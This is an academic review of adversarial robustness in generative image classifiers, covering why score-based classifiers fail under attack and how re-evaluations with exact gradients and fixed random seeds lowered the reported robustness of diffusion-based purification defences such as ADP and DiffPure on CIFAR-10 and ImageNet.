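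The group also trained a PixelCNN++ with one output component per class. It reached 3.05 bits per dimension but labelled only 25.48% of the images correctly. (Li's group cite 72.4% for another version.) Adding a classification loss with a weight of 1,000 raised the accuracy to 85.78% but worsened the likelihood to 3.34 bits per dimension. This adds about 890 bits per image, while the label carries at most 3.32 bits of information.

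The score-based classifier reached high accuracy without such a term, so the calculation alone does not explain why it failed under attack. But it does show how small a difference can decide the label. To be 99.999% sure of one label out of ten, a classifier only needs that label to lead each of the others by

$$\log_2 10 + \log_2 \frac{0.99999}{0.00001} \approx 20\text{ bits}.$$

Even if the correct label leads by 100 bits, an attacker who can change all 3,072 colour values needs to gain only 0.033 bits per value on average. Likelihoods vary far more than this between images. Fetaya and colleagues point out that an image paired with the wrong label therefore does not have an unusually low likelihood, even under a model that classifies well.

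### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can fool

Fetaya and colleagues prove that even a good density model is not guaranteed to be robust. Their example has two equally common classes in a space of $d$ dimensions. Almost all points of class 0 lie in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius $1+\Delta$, and a small share $\lambda_1$ lies inside the ball of radius 1. Class 1 lies mostly between radius 2 and radius 3, with an even smaller share $\lambda_2$ inside the same ball.

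The model is exact for class 1. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius $1+\Delta$. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so this puts almost everything in the shell, as it should. But the inner ball gets a share of only $(1+\Delta)^{-d}$ instead of $\lambda_1$. For a point in the inner ball, the true probability of class 0 and the model's probability are

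$$p(0|x) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}, \qquad q(0|x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_2(1+\Delta)^d}.$$

With $d = 3072$, $\Delta = 0.01$, $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-6}$, the model labels 99.995% of ordinary inputs correctly, and encoding an input with the model takes only about 0.0015 bits more than with the true distribution. In the inner ball, the true probability of class 0 is 99%, but the model assigns it about $5\times10^{-8}$. An attacker can move any class 0 point in the shell inwards by about 1% of its length and get a confident wrong label. This works for almost half of all inputs. Rejecting unlikely inputs would not help, because the model's density is higher in the ball than in the shell.

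The general result holds for any required closeness between the model and the data, any level of confidence and any size of perturbation. If the dimension is high enough, there is a pair of distributions for which such an attack works on more than a third of inputs.

In one hand-built example, a model is wrong only in a region that contains one in 20,000 data points, so the error hardly affects its likelihood. However, an attacker can move half of the data points into that region. The example rules out a general proof that good likelihoods imply robustness, but because it was built by hand, it does not show that trained models make this kind of error.

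### What lies between two images

Fetaya and colleagues also tested classifiers built on GLOW, a normalizing flow, with a detector that rejected low-likelihood images. One attack started from a real image of another class and moved it towards the target image, while keeping the wrong label and a likelihood above the detector's threshold. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image but on no MNIST image.

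They suspected that the difference lay in the region the attack had to cross, so they blended pairs of images from different classes:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_0, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

On MNIST, blends of two digits had a lower likelihood than the digits themselves, and every blend passed the detector for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends of 1,179 pairs were on average slightly more likely than the real images. All of these blends passed the detector, although it rejected about a fifth of the real test images.

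To find out why, the group replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were still easy to recognise from the same pixels, and accuracy stayed at 98%. But the number of bits needed to describe an image rose from 1.10 to 4.58 per dimension, and blends now behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. The group concluded that the amount of detail unrelated to the class caused the problem. This is good evidence about blends, because the experiment changed the suspected cause and left the classification task almost unchanged. The group did not report attacks on these images, so the experiment does not show whether irrelevant detail also makes the labels fragile.

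Unlike some other generative classifiers, the score-based classifier generally assigns lower likelihood to blends of two images than to the images themselves, as Zimmermann and colleagues found with 500 pairs from CIFAR-10. It still failed on every attacked image, so high likelihood between images cannot be the general cause of such failures.

However, blending reveals little about the region close to an image. If the colour values of two photographs typically differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the photographs are about 17 apart in ℓ2 distance. Zimmermann's group measured 24 positions along each line, which would put neighbouring positions about 0.7 apart. The ℓ2 attack moves an image by at most 0.5, so it could not reach even the first blend. Another limitation is that the test measures the total likelihood, whereas the label depends on differences in likelihood between classes.

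A more direct test would record the likelihoods at every step of the attack. If an altered horse image's likelihood under the ship class rises, the model has put density for ships too close to horses. If its likelihood under the horse class mainly falls, the model gives too little density to slightly altered horses. The attack already computes all ten likelihoods, but the group reported only the final accuracy.

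### Why blur raises the likelihood

Unnatural images other than blends can also get high likelihoods. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes an algorithm that searches diffusion models for images with a higher density than ordinary samples. The most likely images it found were blurry. Other settings produced cartoons, which were also more likely than ordinary samples even though the training data contained none. The score-based classifier also gave CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood when they were blurred, but it labelled fewer of them correctly.

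A Gaussian model shows how both can happen. Describe an image by 3,072 independent components, some for coarse structure and some for fine detail, each with mean zero and its own variance $v$. A component with value $x$ contributes

$$-\frac{x^2}{2v} - \frac12\log(2\pi v)$$

to the log-density. The average of $x^2/v$ is 1, so the first part costs half a nat per component on average, or 0.72 bits. Setting the component to zero saves that cost, however large or small its usual variation. If blur removes the finer half of the components, the image becomes about 1,100 bits more likely, an improvement of 0.36 bits per dimension.

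Suppose one of the fine components has mean $+m$ for class A and $-m$ for class B. It contributes $2mx/v$ to the evidence for A over B, which drops to zero with $x$. So blur can add more than a thousand bits to the likelihood under every label while erasing the few dozen bits that distinguished the right label from the others.

By contrast, adding noise lowers the likelihood. Noise of variance $n$ lowers the log-density of a component with variance $v$ by $n/(2v)$ on average. This drop is large when $v$ is small, as it is for the fine detail in natural images. Zimmermann and colleagues measured both effects, but it is a conjecture that the imbalance between coarse and fine structure explains them.

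*Do Deep Generative Models Know* (2018) supports a similar account for normalizing flows, which can assign a higher likelihood to images from another dataset than to their training images. For a simplified type of flow, the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model explain the difference.

Removing one frequency band at a time from real images would test this account. If it is right, the likelihood should rise by about half a nat for each component removed, and the true label's lead should shrink most when the removed band contains the evidence for the class. The account would explain the results on blurred images but not the adversarial ones, because the attacker chooses changes for their effect on the label and need not smooth anything.

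### Is Euclidean distance only useful for digits?

Zimmermann and colleagues offer two conjectures about why ABS was robust on MNIST and their own classifier was not on CIFAR-10. The first concerns Euclidean distance, which the guarantee for ABS depends on. This distance works for digits but matches human perception poorly on photographs. For example, adding 0.05 to every colour value makes a picture slightly brighter without changing what it shows, but moves it by 2.8, more than five times the usual ℓ2 limit.

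The mismatch between Euclidean distance and human perception may well explain why ABS classified CIFAR-10 so poorly. It explains fragility less convincingly, because the attacker's limit is also a Euclidean distance. A classifier that separated the classes by wide Euclidean margins would withstand the attack even if those distances meant nothing to people. The score-based classifier does not use such distances, so it lacks the guarantee that ABS has. But a classifier can be robust without a guarantee, so this cannot be the full explanation.

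On MNIST, Fetaya and colleagues' best flow models labelled 99% of clean digits correctly, but a standard gradient-based attack with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 fooled them on every image. The group still call their MNIST models robust, because the detector caught almost all of these altered images. ABS kept 80% of its labels at the same limit. So having digits as inputs is not enough to make a generative classifier robust, and something about ABS must have helped. It differs from the flows in its Euclidean scores, its small latent space and its separate model for each digit.

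To find out, researchers could change one of these at a time on the same images. They could start by attacking a score-based classifier trained on MNIST, a test that Zimmermann's group did not report. If it failed as badly as the flows, the complexity of photographs could not be the main reason score-based classifiers fail on CIFAR-10.

### Too many latent dimensions

The group's second conjecture comes from *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (2020), in which Chen, Xie and Zhu attacked ABS with better gradients than earlier work had used. To differentiate through ABS's latent search, they let the search finish, took five steps back from the solution, and ran the search forward again from there, which is short enough to backpropagate through.

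They tested ABS on threes and fives with latent vectors of different lengths. The table lists the average ℓ2 norm of the successful perturbations, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. The second row is for an attack based on Schott et al.'s Latent Descent method.

| Attack | 8 dimensions | 16 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Xie and Zhu | 4.85 | 4.14 | 3.90 |
| Based on Latent Descent | 6.16 | 5.65 | 5.34 |

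With pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the first row becomes 2.4, 2.1 and 2.0. Schott's group found a median of 2.3 for the original ABS, which has eight latent dimensions. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different networks and different numbers of digits, but better gradients do not appear to eliminate the robustness of ABS.

ABS became easier to fool as the latent vector grew longer. Chen, Xie and Zhu examined the decoders' outputs for the altered images and found that the decoder trained on threes could not produce a good five with eight latent dimensions, but could with 32. They describe this as a "hole" in the latent space, a region from which the decoder produces images unlike its training data. Restricting the search to more common latent vectors did not significantly improve the results. They suggest matching the length of the latent vector to the number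 of dimensions in which the images vary, but leave this for future work.

They ran the same comparison on DefenseGAN, which replaces an image with the closest one its generator can produce and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The average perturbation fell only slightly, from 5.76 with eight dimensions to 5.57 with 32. A flexible generator seems to harm robustness more when the label depends on which generator matches the image best.

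The score-based classifier is an extreme case. Its latent vector is the end point of the probability-flow ODE and has 3,072 numbers, as many as the image. Because the flow is reversible, every image has an end point under every label, and running the ODE backwards from there reproduces the image exactly. The classifier can therefore reject a wrong label only because of the density of the end point and the stretching along the path, never because that label's generator cannot produce the image.

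This is a plausible reason for the contrast with ABS, but the direct evidence covers only two digits and a range from 8 to 32 dimensions. The decline also slows within that range, since the first doubling shortened the perturbation by 0.71 and the second by only 0.24. A better test would use artificial images with a known number of underlying dimensions and vary the latent vector's size from below that number to the number of pixels. It would also show whether it helps to match the latent vector's size to the number of underlying dimensions.

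### Errors where the training images never go

Another possible cause is that the network learns the score from training images with Gaussian noise added, so it has to be accurate only where such noisy images are common. An attacker can search for inputs outside those regions, where the score may be inaccurate.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its total length is then about $0.01\sqrt{3072} = 0.55$, slightly more than the attacker's ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But Gaussian noise spreads over all directions, and its component in any particular direction is typically only about 0.01. Moving an image by 0.5 in the attacker's chosen direction would take a 50-standard-deviation draw. Training at this noise level practically never includes such an input, unless another photograph lies there. Noise often reaches that far only when its standard deviation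 is around 0.25, which is enough to drown out most of the fine detail.

The problem is even worse for the wrong labels. The network learns the score for ships only from noisy pictures of ships, but classifying a picture of a horse also requires the ship score at that picture. At low noise levels, training never covers this combination, even if the picture is unaltered. Nine of the ten likelihoods that decide a label therefore depend on how well the network generalises beyond its training inputs.

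A small error in the gradients can be enough to change the label. Suppose the model's estimate of the difference between the gradients of two labels' log-likelihoods is off by an error vector of length $\eta$. Moving an image by a distance of 0.5 along this vector changes the gap between the log-likelihoods by about $0.5\eta$ more than it should. Overturning a lead of 100 bits, or 69 nats, therefore takes $\eta \approx 140$. At a noise level of 0.01, the target the network learns to predict has a typical length of $\sqrt{3072}/0.01 \approx 5{,}500$, so an error of about 2.5% of that length would be enough. This assumes that the error keeps its direction over the whole step and that the true gradients do not counteract it.

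Chen, Dong and colleagues have indirect evidence from their diffusion classifier, which compares denoising errors instead of ODE likelihoods. On adversarial images, their trained model had a much larger diffusion loss than an ideal model with the lowest possible loss on both the training and the test images. They attribute this to either an inaccurate density or a large gap between the likelihood and its lower bound. The score-based classifier does not use that bound, so only the first cause could apply to it. However, the ideal model has in effect memorised the test images, so a trained model would have a higher loss even if its density were quite accurate.

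Errors in the learned score are easy to check for in the score-based classifier, because the adjoint gradient and the network's output for a clean image differ only if the learned score is imperfect. One could compare this difference on ordinary and adversarial images. A much larger difference on the adversarial images would point to errors in the score. A small difference would be less conclusive, because the network could have consistently learned the score of a wrong density.

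A test on artificial data would show the cause of the failure more clearly. The true score of a mixture of Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions has a formula, so one could build one classifier on this formula and another on a trained network, then attack both in the same way. If only the network-based classifier failed, the cause would be the error in the learned score. If both failed, the classes would be too close together for the chosen perturbation size.

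### Could any classifier have done better?

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, show that under certain conditions every classifier has adversarial examples. They assume that each image is the output $g(z)$ of a generator, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector with $d$ dimensions. The generator must also be smooth, in the sense that

$$\|g(z)-g(z')\| \le \omega(\|z-z'\|_2)$$

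for some increasing function $\omega$ that is small for small distances. They assume nothing about the classifier.

Let $r(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest generated image with a different label. If no label covers more than half of the images, then

$$P(r(x)\le\eta) \ge 1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}.$$

The proof uses a property of Gaussian distributions. If a region contains half of the probability, then adding all points within a distance of 2 gives a region that contains at least 97.7%, in any number of dimensions. A typical latent vector has a length of about $\sqrt d$, so in high dimensions a step of 2 is relatively short. A smooth generator $g$ turns this step into a short step between images. If $g$ never stretches distances by more than a factor of $L$, at least 83% of images lie within $2L$ of one with a different label.

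The theorem also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space. The theorem therefore can't explain why a person still sees a horse when the classifier's label has changed to ship. It also bounds the size of the change but not how visible it is.

Their calculation for CIFAR-10 still allows for quite robust classifiers. Using a generator with 100 latent dimensions, they calculate that a quarter of images must have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's length. If colour values are typically around 0.5, an image has a length of about 28, and 10% of that is more than five times the usual ℓ2 limit. (Measuring lengths from mid-grey instead of black would roughly halve the figure.) Much smaller perturbations fooled actual networks.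 For a quarter of images, a change of 0.02% of the image's length fooled an ordinary WideResNet, and 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one.

Changes that lead to another generated image had to be larger, about 0.6% for the ordinary WideResNet. Fawzi and colleagues prove that replacing each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it can raise the resistance to arbitrary changes to at least half this value. Most of the 30-fold gap between 0.02% and 0.6% is therefore avoidable in principle, although finding the nearest generated image is difficult in practice.

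The score-based model has 3,072 latent dimensions instead of 100, which might seem to make the theorem much stronger. But the generator still has to produce the variation found in real images. If average brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the generator must stretch some distances by a factor of at least $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. With ten equally common classes, a more precise version of the theorem then guarantees a perturbation within the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for at most

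$$10\left[\Phi\left(1.28+\frac{0.5}{5.5}\right)-0.9\right] \approx 15\%$$

of images, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The attack on the score-based classifier succeeded on all of them. It is also doubtful whether the theorem's conditions hold for this model, because Fawzi and colleagues note that a generator with a different function for each class can count as non-smooth.

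Testing this explanation would require measuring how strongly the flow from noise to images stretches distances, calculating the resulting bound, and comparing it with the smallest perturbations that fool the classifier, which Zimmermann's group did not measure.

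## Why did defences that clean images with a score model report robustness?

*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) reported that cleaning images with a score model kept 70% of CIFAR-10 labels correct under attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Zimmermann and colleagues compared this result with the 0% that their score-based classifier scored at the same limit that year, but the two systems use the score in different ways.

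The score-based classifier labels an image using only the likelihood it computes for each label. In Yoon's system, the score network is not given labels. It cleans the image, a step called purification, and an ordinary discriminative network, a WideResNet, then labels the cleaned version. Purification might therefore work even if likelihoods give fragile labels.

In their attacks, Zimmermann's group followed the gradient through their whole classifier, while Yoon's group relied on methods that approximate the gradient or estimate it from outputs. When other researchers attacked purifiers with better gradients, accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points. Some robustness remained, and how much of it is real depends on whether the attacker is allowed to know the purifier's random choices.

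### How the cleaning works

Older purifiers, such as the one in *Stochastic Security*, typically took more than 1,000 random steps to clean an image. Yoon's group wanted far fewer. Their method, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), adds Gaussian noise once and then follows the learned score without any further randomness:

$$x_0 = x' + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I), \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\,s_\theta(x_{t-1}),$$

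where $x'$ is the image that may contain an attack, $s_\theta$ is the score network and $\alpha$ is the step size.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is meant to drown out the adversarial perturbation, and it also makes the input resemble the noisy pictures that the score network was trained on. The noise is much longer than the perturbation overall, at about 13.9 against at most 1.74, but along the perturbation's direction it is typically only 0.25. It therefore hardly hides a full-strength ℓ∞ perturbation. Someone who knew both the clean and the attacked image could tell, more than 99.9% of the time, which one the Gaussian noise had been added to. The noise partly hides an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5, for which the same guess would be right 84% of the time.

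The step size adapts to the image. Yoon and colleagues treat the density near any point as roughly Gaussian, so the score is about $-(x-\mu)/w$ for some centre $\mu$ and width $w$. A step of size $\alpha$ then multiplies the score by $1-\alpha/w$. They want every step to shrink the score by a share $\lambda$ of 5%, which requires $\alpha = \lambda w$. To estimate $w$, they take a tiny trial step $\delta$ and measure how much the score changes:

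$$\alpha_t = \lambda\delta\left(1-\frac{s_\theta(x_t)^\top s_\theta\big(x_t+\delta s_\theta(x_t)\big)}{\|s_\theta(x_t)\|^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

For example, if the one-dimensional score is $-x/4$, the formula gives $\alpha = 0.2$. A step from $x=2$, where the score is −0.5, leads to $x=1.9$, where the score is −0.475, or 5% smaller in magnitude.

Since the noise differs from run to run, ADP cleans each image ten times, averages the label probabilities and picks the label with the highest average. Using more than ten runs brought no further gain.

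### What the first attacks on it found

The WideResNet labels 95.8% of clean images correctly on its own and none after a PGD attack. When the attacker used only the WideResNet's gradients and ignored the purifier, ADP kept about 80% of the labels. The stronger attacks took the purifier into account, and Yoon's group ran them on versions with and without the added noise:

| Attack | With noise | Without noise |
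|---|---|---|
| None | 86.14% | 90.60% |
| BPDA | 70.01% | 76.87% |
| Joint attack, score | 70.61% | 80.81% |
| Joint attack, full | 78.39% | 80.58% |
| SPSA | 80.80% | 47.6% |

BPDA takes the WideResNet's gradient at the cleaned image. The two joint attacks combine the WideResNet's gradient with a second direction. One uses the score network's output, and the other uses the change the purifier makes to the image. SPSA is a query attack that changes the input slightly in many random directions (1,280 queries here) and estimates a gradient from the outputs. Against the noisy version, the BPDA and joint attacks also averaged over 15 noise draws.

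Without the added noise, SPSA did much better than the attacks that use gradients, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. The group acknowledge that the version without noise is vulnerable to an attack that estimates the gradient of the whole purification process, and present the noise as the remedy.

The noise did stop SPSA, but that is weak evidence of robustness. SPSA compares outputs for slightly different inputs, and random noise in the purifier also changes those outputs, so the estimated gradient gets worse whether or not adversarial examples exist. Other results point to a weak attack as well. With a little noise ($\sigma = 0.05$), BPDA reduced the accuracy to 6%, although it had left 77% with no noise at all. It would be odd for a small amount of noise to destroy a robustness that was really there. (The version without noise also used hand-tuned step sizes, so noise was not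 the only difference.)

The headline robust accuracy had also not converged. Averaging over more noise draws lowered it from 76.46% with one draw to 70.01% with 15 and 67.60% with 50. Yoon and colleagues also define an attack that uses the full gradient of the purifier and classifier together, but their tables of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 include no result for it.

These gaps matter when comparing ADP with adversarial training, because the adversarially trained networks had faced attacks that used their true gradients and ADP had not. The best adversarially trained model that Yoon's group list reached 64.08%.

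### A certificate for small ℓ2 changes

Adding Gaussian noise also makes it possible to calculate a certificate, using a technique called randomised smoothing. Suppose that under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ the most common label comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. If the classifier always outputs the most common label, no ℓ2 change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

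can alter its decision, where $\Phi$ is again the Gaussian distribution function.

Yoon's group estimated the two probabilities from 100 noisy copies of each of 100 test images and call the result approximate. Even if all 100 copies of an image get the same label, one can be 95% confident only that $p_A$ exceeds 0.97. That gives a radius of 0.47, just short of the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

The certificate provides almost no information about the 70% figure, which concerns ℓ∞ changes. These changes can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. For the certificate to cover that length with $\sigma=0.25$, the classifier would have to label all but about two in a trillion noisy copies correctly.

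### Attacks with better gradients

In 2022 Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which cleans images with a full diffusion model. It runs the forward process a tenth of the way, which makes the image visibly noisy, and then runs the reverse process to recover a clean image. Unlike ADP, it draws fresh random noise in the reverse steps too. They attacked it with AutoAttack, computed the gradients with the adjoint method, and reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

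Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint gradients might be inaccurate, because they depend on the accuracy of the numerical solver. They used ordinary backpropagation instead, and to fit it in memory they computed the gradient through a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps.

Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the gradients came from the adjoint method and 46.84% when they came from the surrogate. The attack found far more adversarial examples with the surrogate's gradients, even though they are only approximate. Zimmermann's group had also used the adjoint method, but their attack succeeded on every image, so more accurate gradients could not have changed their result.

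Lee and Kim then compared BPDA with attacks that use the direct gradients of several defences. GDMP is another diffusion-based purifier, and DISCO cleans images without a diffusion model:

| Defence | BPDA | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

For ADP, their BPDA result is close to what Yoon's group found with 50 noise draws. The fall to 33.48% is therefore probably due to a better attack, not to a difference in how they rebuilt the defence.

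A small example shows why BPDA does badly here. Suppose the classifier's loss has gradient (3, 1) along two directions, and the purifier removes 99% of any change in the first direction but none in the second. The true gradient with respect to the input is then (0.03, 1), so an ℓ2 attacker should push almost entirely in the second direction. BPDA instead follows (3, 1), which puts most of the perturbation in the first direction, where the purifier removes nearly all of it. For a perturbation of the same length, this raises the loss only about a third as much as following the true gradient.

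AutoAttack, the standard test, was also too weak. Under it, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% and ADP's was 59.53%, which are 17 and 26 points higher, respectively, than under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim recommend testing diffusion-based purifiers using PGD with EOT, with gradients computed by direct backpropagation if memory allows and from a surrogate otherwise. They note that this largely follows advice Croce and colleagues gave in 2022 for defences that adapt at test time.

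The adjoint method can make a harmful defence look useful. Lee and Kim tested SODEF, which has no diffusion model but whose developers had also used adjoint gradients to evaluate it. The underlying classifier had a robust accuracy of 53.69%. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but robust accuracy was only 49.28% when it used direct backpropagation.

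Chen, Dong and colleagues used checkpointing to compute exact gradients for DiffPure. They attacked 512 test images with 200 PGD steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step. This reduced the ℓ∞ accuracy from the claimed 71.29% to 44.53%. Sampling error on 512 images is about two percentage points, so the result agrees well with Lee and Kim's 46.84%.

Under the ℓ2 norm, with a limit of 0.5, the claimed robust accuracy of 80.60% fell only to 75.59%. This figure and the 44.53% under ℓ∞ come from different noise settings. The setting that gave 75.59% under ℓ2 gave 40.62% under ℓ∞, while the one that gave 44.53% under ℓ∞ gave 72.65% under ℓ2. Lee and Kim also found a much smaller drop under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞, with DiffPure keeping 79.45%. Purification probably works better under this limit because the perturbation is shorter relative to the noise.

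These numbers may not be final. DiffPure's gradients vary so much from draw to draw that Chen's group would have recommended averaging 640 of them per step, but they used ten to save computation. They also found that part of the perturbation survived the cleaning and was enough to fool the discriminative network that classifies the purified image. The attack did not make the diffusion model turn the image into a picture of another class.

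### Fixing the random draws

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) cite another re-evaluation that measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack at 45.83%, and list *DiffBreak* (2025) among the studies that found its robustness overstated. Liu and Wei then asked how much of the remaining accuracy was due to randomness.

They choose a random seed for each batch of images and each diffusion step, which determines all the noise the purifier will add. With the noise fixed, the purifier always gives the same output for the same input. They run PGD on this fixed purifier and test the altered image with the same seeds, so the attacker knows what noise the purifier will add.

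On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 100 forward and 100 reverse steps, the results for changes up to 8/255 were:

| Random draws | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free | None | 86.0% |
| Free | PGD | 71.9% |
| Free | PGD with EOT | 59.3% |
| Same in attack and test | PGD | 23.7% |

The attack took 40 steps, and EOT averaged over 15 draws. This is a lighter attack than the one Chen's group used, which may explain why the EOT figure is higher than theirs. Liu and Wei report that a concurrent study that also fixed the randomness got 16.8%.

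On 200 ImageNet images, with changes of up to 4/255, fixing the draws reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. Full gradients took too much computation at this image size, so Liu and Wei used BPDA. BPDA did poorly against the purifiers that Lee and Kim tested, so 29.5% is probably too high.

To confirm that the mismatch between draws protects the purifier, Liu and Wei computed perturbations under one seed and tested them under another. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 went back up to 77.4%. Perturbations for the same image under two different seeds pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.08. A perturbation computed with EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with the best one for a particular seed.

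They explain the effect of these correlations with a geometric model. In this model, each clean image has one direction in which its label changes easily, and the label flips once a perturbation moves far enough in that direction. A perturbation of length 1.08 that has a correlation of 0.17 with this direction moves only 0.18 along it, and the rest of its length does not help flip the label. In their tests, attacks with a higher correlation did leave fewer labels intact. However, none of the attacks with free draws exceeded a correlation of about 0.2, so these attacks do not show what happens between 0.2 and 1.

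### What the purifier does to a perturbation

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals. The attacked images started at an ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the clean ones. Adding noise increased the distance to 9.0, and denoising reduced it only to 3.6. Images with small random changes instead of adversarial ones ended up equally far from the originals.

The purifier's random draws decide most of where an image lands. Liu and Wei estimate that they cause about 170 times as much variance in the output as small changes to the input do. But with the draws fixed, a clean image and its slightly altered copies end up close together, in a new place. They express this as a compression rate,

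$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

where $f$ is the purifier with fixed draws and $\eta$ is a small random change. A rate of 0.23 means that the purifier shrinks the change to 23% of its length. The classifier then faces a much smaller perturbation than the attacker put in.

Changes to an image shrink because steps along the score pull nearby points together. For a Gaussian with variance $v$ in some direction, a small step $h$ along the score multiplies any change in that direction by $1-h/v$. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and $h=0.00001$, the factor is 0.9, and twenty such steps leave 12% of the change. With a standard deviation of 1, the same twenty steps leave almost all of it. So the purifier mostly removes changes in directions where natural images hardly vary, and preserves changes that resemble natural variation.

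The compression rate predicts the fixed-draw accuracy fairly well. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone can withstand on each image, and calculated on how many images the shrunken perturbation would be too small to matter. They compared three ways of running the diffusion model. "Reverse only" skips the initial noise, and DDIM adds noise at the start but none during the reverse steps:

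| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (DDPM) | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The prediction overestimates the robustness of the two better purifiers. Some overestimation is expected, because the rate describes compression in random directions, while an attacker can search for the directions that the purifier compresses least.

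These results suggest that purification provides some real robustness. Under attack at this limit, an ordinary WideResNet keeps none of its labels, while the standard purifier keeps nearly a quarter even when the attacker knows every random draw. The reverse-only version kept 43.0% when run with 150 steps instead of 100. That figure was measured against only one kind of attack, run for 40 steps, and is well below the 70.90% that Chen's group measured for the best adversarially trained network.

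### Is it fair to tell the attacker the draws?

With fixed seeds, the attacker knows the exact noise the defence will draw, which is more than white-box access usually includes. A real defender could draw fresh, secret noise for every image, and could then object that the 23.7% figure applies to a system nobody would deploy.

The objection has mathematics on its side. Let $e(\delta,\xi)$ be 1 if the perturbation $\delta$ causes an error under the random draws $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. Then

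$$\max_\delta\,\mathbb E_\xi\left[e(\delta,\xi)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb E_\xi\left[\max_\delta\,e(\delta,\xi)\right].$$

On the left, the attacker has to choose one perturbation before the defence makes its random draws, while on the right, the attacker can choose a different one for every draw, as in the fixed-seed test. So even a perfect attacker may do worse when the draws are secret.

For example, a purifier might have two equally likely settings. Raising a certain input value by 0.5 flips the label under the first setting, and lowering it by 0.5 flips the label under the second. An attacker who knows the setting always succeeds, while one who has to guess succeeds half the time, even with a better gradient.

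Liu and Wei attribute the whole gap between free and fixed draws to gradient masking, but their experiment does not establish this. The attacker may have failed to find a perturbation that works for most draws, which would be gradient masking, or no such perturbation may exist.

The correlations between the best perturbations for different draws roughly indicate how much averaging over more draws can help. Suppose these perturbations share one common component and are otherwise unrelated. If any two have a correlation of 0.08, the common component has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.08}\approx0.28$ with each. Averaging over infinitely many draws would then raise the attacker's correlation from the measured 0.17 to only 0.28. If these simple assumptions hold, EOT with more draws would break more labels, but a considerable part of the gap would remain.

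The usefulness of that remaining part depends on how many times the attacker can try. If an altered image gets a wrong label on 30% of draws, there is a 97% chance that ten submissions produce at least one error. (Clean images sometimes get wrong labels too, so a fair test would submit them equally often.) The defender could average many runs to prevent lucky draws, as ADP does with ten, but the more runs the defender averages, the closer the classifier comes to the averaged function that EOT attacks.

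A test with fixed draws therefore measures how well the purifier removes perturbations, while a test with free draws and a strong EOT attack measures protection against an attacker who has one attempt and cannot predict the noise. For the standard purifier on CIFAR-10, the first figure is at most about 24% and the second is at most about 45%, though the second could fall further with more averaging.

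### Adding still more noise

Some researchers have responded by making purifiers noisier. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing purifiers use too little noise, to avoid destroying the image's content. With too much noise, the reverse process may produce a clean picture of the wrong class. In a one-dimensional example with clusters at +1 and −1, heavy noise can move a point from +1 so far that denoising takes it to −1.

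To allow more noise, they steer the reverse process so that the cleaned image lands in a ring around the input, neither too close nor too far away. Staying close would preserve the content, but a cleaned image very close to an adversarial example might still be in the nearby region where the classifier errs. They also add extra noise during the reverse steps.

NADD takes fewer than 38 diffusion steps and cleans an ImageNet picture in 1.08 seconds on an H100 processor, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's multi-run purifier. The small number of steps also makes it practical to backpropagate through the entire defence. The difficulty of doing this was one of the main obstacles to testing DiffPure.

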